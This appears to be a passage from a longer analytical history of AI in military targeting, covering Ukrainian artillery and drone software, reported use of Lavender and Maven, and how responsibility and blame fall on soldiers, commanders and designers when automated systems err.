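GIS Arta also helps match guns to targets. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* explains that the program gathers reports from drones, satellites, radars that trace enemy shellfire, and forward observers with mobile phones. When a user selects a target on the screen, the program highlights the batteries within range. It also takes into account which ammunition would suit the target, so a mortar team might be given soldiers in the open while a howitzer is given a vehicle.

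GIS Arta does tactical fire direction, the job that American gunners in the 1980s often refused to leave to TACFIRE. It may be easier to accept because the user picks the target and can see which guns could attack it. But a fire mission that is ready in 30 seconds leaves the user hardly any time to question the observer who reported the target, so the user has to rely on the observer's report.

Delta makes those reports easier to check. It began as a digital map and now includes drone video, mission planning and messaging. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how every enemy object on the map has a classification, a picture and details of its source. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-delayed plan to link all its forces' data.) A Ukrainian gunner who doubts a marked position can contact the person who reported it. He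 can then judge the observer as well as the software, which is closer to how soldiers trusted one another over the radio.

He can't do this for every target. Military personnel enter more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, or about 20,000 a day. A program called Avengers also searches thousands of video streams at once. According to the defence ministry, it automatically detected about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in 2024. The ministry says Avengers can tell decoys from real targets. CSIS gives no rate of false detections, and the same tank could presumably be counted several times.

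In the New York Times report *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps said that it once took at least 20 minutes to fire the first shell after an enemy position was reported, and now takes three to five. Most of the time saved could have come from passing messages faster rather than thinking less about each target. He spoke as a staff officer, and infantry waiting for the shells might care more about where they landed than how soon they were fired.

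### Why some tools spread quickly

The Japan Times (2022) reported that headquarters in Kyiv sent Delta to the southern front when the program had "barely been tested in battle". Ukrainian troops were struggling to advance there and badly needed to know where the Russians were. In a later defence ministry survey of about 10,000 service members, described by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the most used programs were Delta, Kropyva and Virazh-Tablet. The survey is good evidence that troops rely on these programs, but soldiers may use one because their unit requires it or because everyone they need to reach is on it.

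People close to the fighting built much of this software. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas region, and a serving territorial defence battalion developed Vezha, Delta's tool for analysing drone video. Delta's lead developer told CSIS that the team had issued more than 30 updates in 2022, or about one every 12 days. A gunner who reported a fault could reasonably hope to see it fixed while he was still at the same position, unlike the American gunners who complained about TACFIRE.

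Volunteers were only part of the reason for the speed. CSIS found that Delta had improved significantly faster since the defence ministry took it over in 2023, despite the usual difficulty of hiring programmers into government. Starlink satellite terminals also gave front-line users the internet connection Delta needs, and soldiers could run the software on their own phones and tablets.

Soldiers did not embrace every tool that Ukrainians built for them. Delta's messaging service was so useful that some units organised their work around it, but technical problems kept others away. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the company Twist Robotics, said that poorly trained do-it-yourself AI kits for drones flooded the front in 2024 and soon failed. His company competes in this market, so he had an interest in criticising cheap kits, but pilots elsewhere reported similar trouble. Being made in Ukraine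 probably helped a tool mainly when its makers tested it with soldiers and kept repairing it. This agrees with Jeffrey Ding's argument about military software and suggests that the soldiers' enthusiasm was less uncritical than it might seem.

### Does AI make drones hit 80 per cent of the time?

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot watches video from its camera and usually flies it into the target. Jamming often breaks the radio link before the drone arrives, so engineers add a small computer that recognises the target in each new picture. The pilot picks the target while he can still see it, and the computer keeps steering if the link fails. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compares this to a camera's autofocus.

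The best-known figures for AI's success in drone strikes come from Max Makarchuk, AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies. In a July 2024 Reuters story carried by NDTV, he said that most first-person-view (FPV) drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent. He predicted that AI could raise the rate to around 80 per cent. Kirichenko wrote in *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare* (2025) that AI had already raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, but he describes no test confirming the increase.

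A drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Michael, had tried AI drones "a couple of times" and found the results "quite inconclusive". The target had to stand out clearly from its background, which was harder in summer. He added that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could also reach the 80 per cent hit rate claimed for AI drones. Euromaidan Press published his remarks in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, a summary of a report by David Hambling.

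If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. The table assumes that Makarchuk's 80 per cent is correct and applies to every pilot.

| Pilot | Hit rate without AI | Drones per hit without AI | Drones per hit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 10 | 1.25 |
| Typical | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1.25 |
| Skilled, by Michael's account | 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

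By these figures, a new pilot would need almost nine fewer drones per hit with AI, and a skilled pilot would need no fewer, so a veteran who sees no use for it and a recruit who depends on it could both be right.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based partly on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, found that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. But Ukrainian forces counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough and did not expect the drone to hit a specific point. That accuracy may be enough against troops in a trench, but a tank could survive a miss by the same distance.

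*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested self-steering drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw". He said it usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but was mediocre on the small drones used near the front. These had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. The institute also described footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

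This finding is consistent with some claims of high accuracy, because AI could work well on the drones that have it and still be rare. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. But the manufacturer's complaints cast doubt on an 80 per cent hit rate for ordinary front-line drones in mid-2025.

### What drone pilots said afterwards

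Pilots remained divided over AI targeting. In September 2025, Bohdan, a pilot whose unit in the 110th Mechanized Brigade had tested it, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". Two months later, a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). Their experiences may differ because they flew different missions. AI has more opportunity to help on a long flight through jamming than in a short attack on infantry among trees, which it had trouble tracking.

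By late 2026 the technology was in regular use. Dozens of Ukrainian units had a self-steering drone from the company The Fourth Law, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In a demonstration for NPR, a company pilot selected a moving car, waited for a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew itself to the car. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), writing in Ukrainian for Radio Svoboda, quote an apparent user who called such help "super" because the AI could see a target a kilometre away that "you may not even see".

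Many units solved the jamming problem another way, with fibre-optic drones. Each drone trails a thin cable that carries its video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 these made up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The cable lets the pilot watch and control the drone until impact. But the popularity of these drones doesn't prove that pilots distrust AI, because pilots might have chosen them for working against jamming and being available in large numbers.

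Most of the pilots' doubts concern what the computer can detect and hit, but some pilots also object to letting it choose targets. Danylo, a pilot in the 108th Territorial Defense Brigade, told Kirichenko that AI could help with targeting only after a person had identified the threat. Vasyl, of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, said that people should not trust algorithms with human lives, an objection that a higher hit rate would not answer.

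With a simple lock, the pilot still decides what to attack, but he may lose the chance to change his mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If jamming has cut the link and a civilian car pulls up beside the target, he can't see the car or call off the attack.

Other functions leave Mex less of the decision. He said that he could set an approximate point several kilometres away and let the system home in once its camera found the target, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. If two trucks are near that point, the computer may in effect choose between them. Channel 4 News' *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war* describes a drone called the Hornet that classifies and attacks vehicles by itself in the last part of its flight. CSIS found in 2025 that people kept the decision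 to attack, but by 2026 that was no longer true of every drone.

Faster training may also make it harder for users to judge the machine. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. They would have little time to learn when those functions fail, and may never develop the skill to fly without them. Honchar, a Ukrainian quoted by The Washington Times (2025), said AI had cut the analysis for a mission from 40 hours to seconds, but that operators' own skills faded as they came to trust it.

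Nearly all this testimony comes from pilots, staff officers and manufacturers. Infantry who call for a drone have a different concern, which is that it could target their own vehicle by mistake. Delta includes a tool that identifies friendly drones, but the tool does not identify friendly soldiers on the ground.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Kirichenko repeats reports that Lavender identified as many as 37,000 possible targets linked to Hamas.

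That number comes from an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. For junior suspects, the officers said, the main check was that the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women. They also said that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand and knew that about 10 per cent were wrong.

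The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The six anonymous officers' account differs from the military's on what officers did, as well as on what to call the software. Busy officers may not have followed the rule, but testimony from six people can't establish how the whole army behaved.

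Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty human commanders required before a strike. They say this in a footnote and don't explain why they prefer one set of reports to the other, so the footnote is a reason to treat the 20-second figure with caution but doesn't refute it.

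The workload makes short checks at least plausible. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, while spending half an hour on each would take 18,500. The army could have done the longer checks, but only by assigning enough analysts to them. A check of the target's sex would miss the most likely mistakes, such as confusing a fighter with another man of the same name or with a civilian who now had his phone.

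Commanders could have caused many wrong strikes by lengthening the target list, even if no officer trusted Lavender too much. Suppose that a program ranks people by how likely they are to be fighters, and that 5 per cent of the first 10,000 names and 15 per cent of the next 20,000 are wrong. A commander who attacks only the first group will have 500 people on his list by mistake. If he wants more targets and includes both groups, he will have 3,500, or about 12 per cent of the list, with the same software and the same officers.

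An officer who knows about those errors and approves a name anyway may know how reliable the machine is and be following an order that accepts its mistakes. He is not showing automation bias in the usual sense, and training him to doubt the machine would do little good unless his commander also let him reject more names. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and the commanders had reason to expect it.

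This explanation also fits the later experiments in which Israeli military personnel were warier of a machine's advice than of a person's, though none of the participants was working under wartime orders. But it does not rule out careless checking. Commanders who accept more errors may also demand more targets, which would leave officers less time to check each one before approving it.

The officers in this dispute worked in intelligence, usually far from the people they were helping to attack. Their accounts don't show whether Israeli infantry in Gaza trusted Lavender, or even knew when it had contributed to a strike nearby.

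### Maven and the war with Iran

The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to help find and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed 20 people using the system to match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. But the staff also shrank a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 20, so the figure may measure hours of staff work instead. The corps developed its use of Maven largely in exercises, where the enemy can't jam or deceive the system as freely as in a war. Some people in the 2003 cell may have done unnecessary work, while others may have caught mistakes.

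In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to send information to senior commanders. Kahn and colleagues say that the commanders could make decisions in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and that such software was key to American forces attacking thousands of targets in a short time.

Speed alone doesn't prove that people had stopped judging. The 2,000 targets that the Pentagon's AI chief said American forces had attacked within 96 hours come to about one every three minutes. If a staff of 20 had reviewed all of them in two 12-hour shifts, ten people would have been on duty at a time, with an average of

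10 × 96 hours ÷ 2,000 targets = 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes per target

Central Command could have used many more people than that and chosen many targets before the war began. Half an hour might be enough to compare a building with recent pictures and a list of protected sites, but it would be far too little to discover that an old intelligence report was wrong about who used it. If Maven displayed that report beside a clear picture and precise coordinates, the target could look better supported than it was.

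The number of proposals that staff rejected would be a better measure of their judgement than the number of targets attacked. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the staff reject 1 per cent. Even if every rejection is correct, four out of five wrong proposals will get through. A headquarters with excellent software and one that approves everything could report the same pace of attacks. To tell them apart, investigators would need the error rate and the rejection rate, along with what the staff could see and how long they spent on each target.

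Front-line American troops have had a different experience of AI from the headquarters staff who use Maven. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks in the Pentagon's plans for rapid adoption. A staff officer may therefore have months of practice with AI recommendations before a platoon leader gets a drone that makes them. The platoon leader may also be supported by a strike without knowing that it began with Maven, in which case he can only trust the air controller and the headquarters that sent it.

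## Who answers when the machine is wrong

When a strike hits the wrong place, investigators can question the observer who reported the target, the officer who cleared the attack and the commander who ordered it, but nobody can punish the software that proposed it. A commander can let a machine make a judgement and still answer for the result, as he does when he relies on a lookout or a gun crew, but only if he has good evidence about how the machine performs and can limit what it does. Otherwise an army may blame nobody, or blame whoever pressed the button. Fear of blame can also lead a soldier to override a machine whose judgement is better than his, or to follow one whose judgement is worse.

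### The people behind a strike

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, his snipers saw movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly cost another his eyesight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

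He had not fired the shots, and his own men had given him the wrong information. But under American doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. The people below him also answer for their own parts, and each could be asked a different question after a machine's mistake.

| Person | Answers for | What an investigator might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Forward observer | The target's location and description | Did he compare the device's location with his map? |
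| Air controller | Clearing the aircraft to attack | Did he hear the coordinates the bomb would use? |
| Fire direction officer | The fire order and the aiming data | Did anyone check the altitude and the weather report? |
| Chief of the gun's crew | The shell, the propellant and the settings on the gun | Did he look before the crew fired? |
| Commander | The decision to attack, and his unit's training and rules | What did he know about how often the machine is wrong? |

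A soldier can be held responsible for a mistake without having committed a crime. To convict him of the war crime of attacking civilians, a court generally has to find that he meant to hit them or, in some tribunals, that he recklessly ignored the risk. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions too.

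Courts judge a commander by what he knew at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had homes across northern Norway destroyed because he wrongly believed Soviet troops were close behind him. American judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly misread the situation. Montgomery thinks AI could help officers comply with the law under this "Rendulic rule". It could also make the rule stricter, since a commander whose screen showed a school beside the target could hardly claim later that he did not know it was there.

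Military discipline covers more conduct than the law of war. An American soldier who carelessly fails to do his job can be guilty of dereliction of duty, even if he meant no harm. A superior can be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility if he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish the crimes. The doctrine does not make him guilty every time a subordinate makes an honest mistake.

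### An extra charge at Fort Sill

The crew of a 105-millimetre howitzer control its range partly by the number of powder bags they load. At Fort Sill, Oklahoma, on 27 September 1989, a specialist was supposed to remove the excess bags from each round and show them to the sergeant in charge of the gun. The specialist failed to do this for one round, and the sergeant did not catch the mistake, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *Charge Error Incident* (ArtyEngineer, 2008), a post on an artillery forum.

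The shell landed on a rifle range, about 10 metres from a group of recruits lining up for dinner. They had eight days of basic training left, according to Crawley. Three died, and a drill sergeant later died of his injuries.

The Army charged the two gunners with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, which could have brought 15 months in confinement and bad-conduct discharges. Major General Raphael Hallada, who commanded the base, decided not to try them. He cited their spotless records and called the accident a mistake that came from "a momentary violation of safety procedures rather than a criminal act". He also doubted a jury would find that they had blatantly disregarded what a reasonably careful person would have done. Hallada said the gunners' officers knew that "this happened on their watch", but the report does not mention charges against the officers.

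All the sergeant had to do was look at some bags of powder, and he faced a homicide charge because he once failed to do it. A perfect gunnery computer would not have prevented his mistake. ArtyEngineer posted the story because he and others had been discussing how crews could still fire outside the safe area when digital links carried the data from the observer to the gun. He wrote that he really felt for the sergeant.

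Suppose a soldier forgets to remove a propellant bag once in 1,000 rounds and his sergeant misses one such error in 50. The gun then fires with the wrong charge once in 50,000 rounds. If the sergeant stops checking because the soldier has always been reliable, the rate rises to one in 1,000, and the sergeant could easily go months without finding out. An officer who supervises a reliable computer runs the same risk.

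### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy that Montgomery found outdated is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. Its latest major revision before 2026, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the quoted phrase has never been clearly defined.

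Other parts of the directive are more specific. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains:

- A weapon must keep to the area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator for more input.
- It must be robust enough to minimise both the chance of failure and the consequences.
- If its operation changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again.
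- Senior officials must review autonomous weapons in addition to the normal review of any new weapon.

These rules make testers and senior officials partly answerable for a weapon before any soldier switches it on. But some weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision don't need the senior review, and the department can waive it for others when the military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of a defence bill, requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers.

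The directive governs weapons, so it leaves a larger gap around decision-support systems. If a program proposes a building and an officer selects it, then under the directive a person has chosen the target, however little he knew about it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the legal writer Noah Tan (2026) called for a more modest change, an update of the existing definitions.

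On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year, so the requirements listed above may have changed. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also for reliable and controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", though with an artillery shell or a missile the operator can correct only the next shot.

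The order also says that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to obligations concerning civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance. It does not settle who is responsible when an AI system mistakes a platoon for the enemy.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the recommendations of decision-support systems. He feared that a hurried rewrite of the directive would cut testing, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into hitting American or allied troops.

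The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that June. Liang reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need a way to intervene and enough data to monitor the system. The system would have to record its target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.

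The records could matter more to an accused soldier than the declaration about ultimate responsibility. After the *Vincennes* accident, investigators could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. Without similar records, an officer who followed a wrong recommendation would have trouble proving what he saw on the screen. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

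### Sparrow's argument that nobody can answer

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that some machines would leave nobody to hold responsible. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
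2. An autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers and users can't fully predict or control.
3. The designers can't fairly answer for those choices, especially if they warned the army about the weapon's limits.
4. The commander can't fairly answer either, because his orders do not determine which target it picks.
5. The machine can't answer, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Therefore nobody can fairly answer, and armies should not use such weapons.

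Sparrow compared an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who can act against his commander's wishes but is too young to bear full responsibility. The resulting "responsibility gap", in which no one can fairly be held responsible, applies mainly to weapons that choose their own targets. It does not apply to AFATDS, a US artillery command system that ranks targets by weights a commander has approved.

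The usual reply is that the fourth premise is wrong, because commanders already answer for things they do not fully control. Artillery shells scatter, and a frightened private may shoot at the wrong person. The commander answers for deciding to use artillery near a village, or for sending an untrained private on patrol. He can likewise answer for choosing an autonomous weapon, where he sends it, and the limits he sets on it.

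Wood develops this reply by comparing the users of AI systems to dog handlers. A handler does not control every movement of his dog, but he knows the animal and decides when to release it, so we can trace responsibility for a bite to him. Wood accepts that an AI system that adapts will rarely be fully predictable, and concludes that its users need enough understanding and judgement to handle it. This is a demanding standard, because a handler trains with the same dog for months, whereas Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models could give a soldier a different model several times a year.

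Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what the commander could know. If tests in similar conditions show that a weapon picks the wrong target twice in 100 attacks, he can weigh that risk against the alternatives and answer for accepting it. If nobody has tested the weapon in those conditions, the figure might be two or 20. He can still answer for using a weapon whose error rate he did not know, but that is a different fault from choosing the wrong target.

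Some failures would remain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary weapons have them too, as when a well-made bomb develops a fault in the air, and few people conclude that armies should be forbidden to drop bombs. Sparrow anticipated the comparison with other weapons and answered that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous. He would say that a fault is different from a choice. The dispute is over whether a program that selects a target is making a decision or is only a mechanism with a known rate of error. The second description fits the systems in this history better, though it would become harder to defend if a system pursued its mission in ways its testers had never seen.

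Lawyers have a similar dispute. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch sees serious obstacles to holding anyone liable for unlawful harm by a fully autonomous weapon. One is that the doctrine of command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a machine can't form the intent that most crimes require. The organisation adds that even if a court did assign liability, that might not serve the purposes of accountability.

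In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics of these weapons compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, which few people do in combat. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the lawyer Marta Bo (2025) rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. She also denies that gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes are inevitable. Legislators could close some of them, for example by making it an offence to field a weapon without adequate tests, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

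### Elish's argument that the wrong person answers

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried that someone would be blamed unfairly. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers, at the expense of the nearest person. Her reasoning can be set out in four steps:

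1. Many people design, buy, program and set up an automated system, so control over it is spread among them.
2. The operator may control little of what it does, though he has a formal duty to watch it and step in.
3. After an accident, what the operator did is easier to see and understand than a decision about software made years earlier.
4. People therefore tend to blame him for more than he could control, and the system and its makers escape much of the blame.

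Elish drew on civilian accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A Patriot operator would closely fit her description. He has a minute to decide, and the computer's classification may be almost his only evidence. If an army blamed him alone, it could leave the classification criteria unchanged, and another crew could make the same mistake.

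But not every operator who takes the blame is a crumple zone. The gunners at Fort Sill had full control over the powder bags and a simple way to check them. It is fair to hold a person responsible to the extent that he could have acted differently with the time and information he had. By that standard, an officer who ignores a correct altitude on his own console bears more responsibility than one whose console never showed it.

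Elish's second premise also depends partly on choices that armies make. Training and a wider air picture would give a Patriot operator more control, and he could then fairly be held responsible for more. An army that provides neither but still calls him responsible is blaming him for errors he lacked the means to avoid.

### How blame can make soldiers trust too little or too much

Suppose that in 100 similar decisions a soldier would make eight errors on his own, while the machine would make five. Each error he makes on his own judgement costs him one unit of blame. Each error he makes by following the machine costs *b* units. If he thinks only about blame, he should follow the machine when

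5 × b < 8 × 1, that is, when b is below 1.6

If *b* is 2, because his superiors think a soldier should never have let a computer decide, he takes ten units of blame for following the machine and eight for ignoring it. He is therefore safer ignoring it, even though its judgement is better than his. If *b* is 0.5, because everyone accepts "the system told me to" as an excuse, he is safer following the machine even if it makes 12 errors.

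| Machine's errors in 100 | b | Blame if he follows it | Blame if he decides himself | Safer for him | Extra errors that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | Decide himself | 3 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | Follow the machine | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 8 | Follow the machine | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 8 | Decide himself | 0 |

Blame alone can therefore make the same soldier either doubt a machine or rely on it too much, even if his opinion of machines hasn't changed. When he would be blamed equally for wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it, his own interest agrees with the army's. This is hard to achieve in practice because *b* depends on what superiors do after an accident, whatever they promised before it.

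Records can also change the calculation, because a soldier's superiors may blame him more if a log shows that he rejected a correct recommendation than if he had never received one. Suppose the log triples the blame for his own errors. Ignoring the better machine then brings him 24 units of blame, so he will follow it even when *b* is 2. But he will also follow the machine that makes 12 errors as long as *b* is below 2, because following it then brings him less than 24 units. Recording only the occasions when soldiers override a system would therefore push them to follow it whether or not it is reliable.

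Most soldiers also care about the people they might hit. Let *h* be what any wrong shot costs a soldier in grief and guilt, whoever is blamed for it. With the better machine and *b* at 2, he should follow it if

5 × (h + 2) < 8 × (h + 1), that is, if h is above ⅔

With the worse machine and *b* at 0.5, he should reject it once *h* is above ½. So if a wrong shot matters to him at least as much as the blame for it, the distortion disappears in both examples. That was presumably true of Ramos, who remembered his stomach dropping at the panicked radio call. Blame seems more likely to distort the judgement of an officer approving names far from the fighting than of a platoon leader whose friends are in front of the gun, though no experiment in this history has measured this.

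For any of this to work, the soldier must also know the error rates. If he doesn't, fear of blame may lead him to do whatever his unit usually does, because an error that everyone would have made is easier to defend.

### Where blame has fallen

A few well-known American accidents give some idea of how military and government institutions have treated the people involved.

| Accident | Part played by machines | What happened to individuals |
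|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Aegis recorded the airliner's height correctly | No discipline; Rogers later received a medal for his service as captain |
| Fort Sill, 1989 | None known | Two gunners charged but not tried |
| US helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994 | The fighters' electronic checks did not identify them as friendly | One officer on a radar aircraft tried and acquitted |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Guided bombs hit the coordinates that planners supplied | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six |
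| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Sailors misunderstood the steering system | The captain and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty |

The *Vincennes* is the clearest case in which the nearest person was not punished. The inquiry led to a proposed letter of censure for the ship's air-defence coordinator, who had passed on the false report of a descent, but Carlucci overruled it. The United States later paid compensation to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. An Iranian family might reasonably say that a government paid but nobody personally answered for the 290 deaths. In that sense the case looks more like Sparrow's gap, though people made the fatal errors.

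In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters, killing 26 people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, cites a government investigation that found 130 human errors that helped cause the accident. With so many errors, it is easy to argue that no single person's was decisive. People will be able to make the same argument after an accident with AI, when those involved will also include programmers and the people who chose the training data.

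After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA punished some of the people who had supplied the target's location or failed to check it. The blame did not fall on the bomber's crew, who had no reason to doubt the coordinates and whose bombs landed where they were aimed. Of the cases in the table, this one matches blame to control most fairly.

The *McCain* collision comes closest to Elish's description. The chief petty officer had been responsible for training sailors on steering controls that he barely understood, and no court tried the people who had designed or bought the controls. But the Navy also held a senior commander responsible, removing the admiral in charge of the fleet.

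The Patriot cases don't provide a comparable test of punishment. The British inquiry into the Tornado looked for causes and had no power to discipline an American crew, but it listed many contributing factors and did not attribute the shootdown to the operators alone.

Five famous accidents can't give a value for *b*, but they suggest that it varies with the setting. The only convictions followed an accident outside combat, where nobody could plead that an enemy seemed about to attack. A soldier might therefore learn on the training range that following a machine puts his career at risk, and learn in war that the risk is fairly small. Some officers do consider who would be held accountable. One in Lushenko's survey set a higher standard of accuracy for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable.

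### Approval without time or information

Armies often keep a person responsible by requiring him to approve what the machine proposes. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target "is not verifying anything", because he can't inspect the reasons behind it. It adds that people can't verify targets fast enough for 1,000 strikes a day.

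The second claim is too strong. Even if each target took four hours to check, about 333 officers working 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 a day. That staff would be large but possible, so a commander who provides too few officers has made a choice he can answer for.

The first claim is harder to meet by hiring people. An officer can study a recommendation for four hours and learn nothing new if the screen shows only the conclusion. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an officer with no independent information who rejects one in ten, more or less at random, will remove about five wrong targets and 95 right ones. The remaining 900 will still include about 45 errors, so the error rate stays at about 5 per cent.

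Another officer might have recent pictures and an intelligence source that the software did not use. If he rejects 60 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones, about 20 errors remain among the 922 targets he approves, or 2.2 per cent. He rejects fewer recommendations than the first officer but exercises far more control. Approval is a meaningful check only if the officer can tell the machine's errors from its successes, and a high rejection rate does not prove that he can.

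*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to set a minimum decision time before an autonomous lethal attack. This would stop commanders from cutting reviews to a few seconds, as Israeli officers alleged had happened in Gaza. But a minimum time would not be enough by itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and lacked the means to use it well. A minimum could also be dangerous, since Montgomery's hypothetical destroyer, with missiles five seconds away, would be sunk if its crew had to wait ten seconds before firing.

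Ramos opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision in close ground combat, but he thinks a machine that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented his own mistake. His snipers and machine gunners agreed, and radio intercepts supported them, so another person asking him to confirm would probably not have changed his decision. A program that compared the target's position with those of his squads might have given him a reason to stop, while leaving him responsible for the decision.

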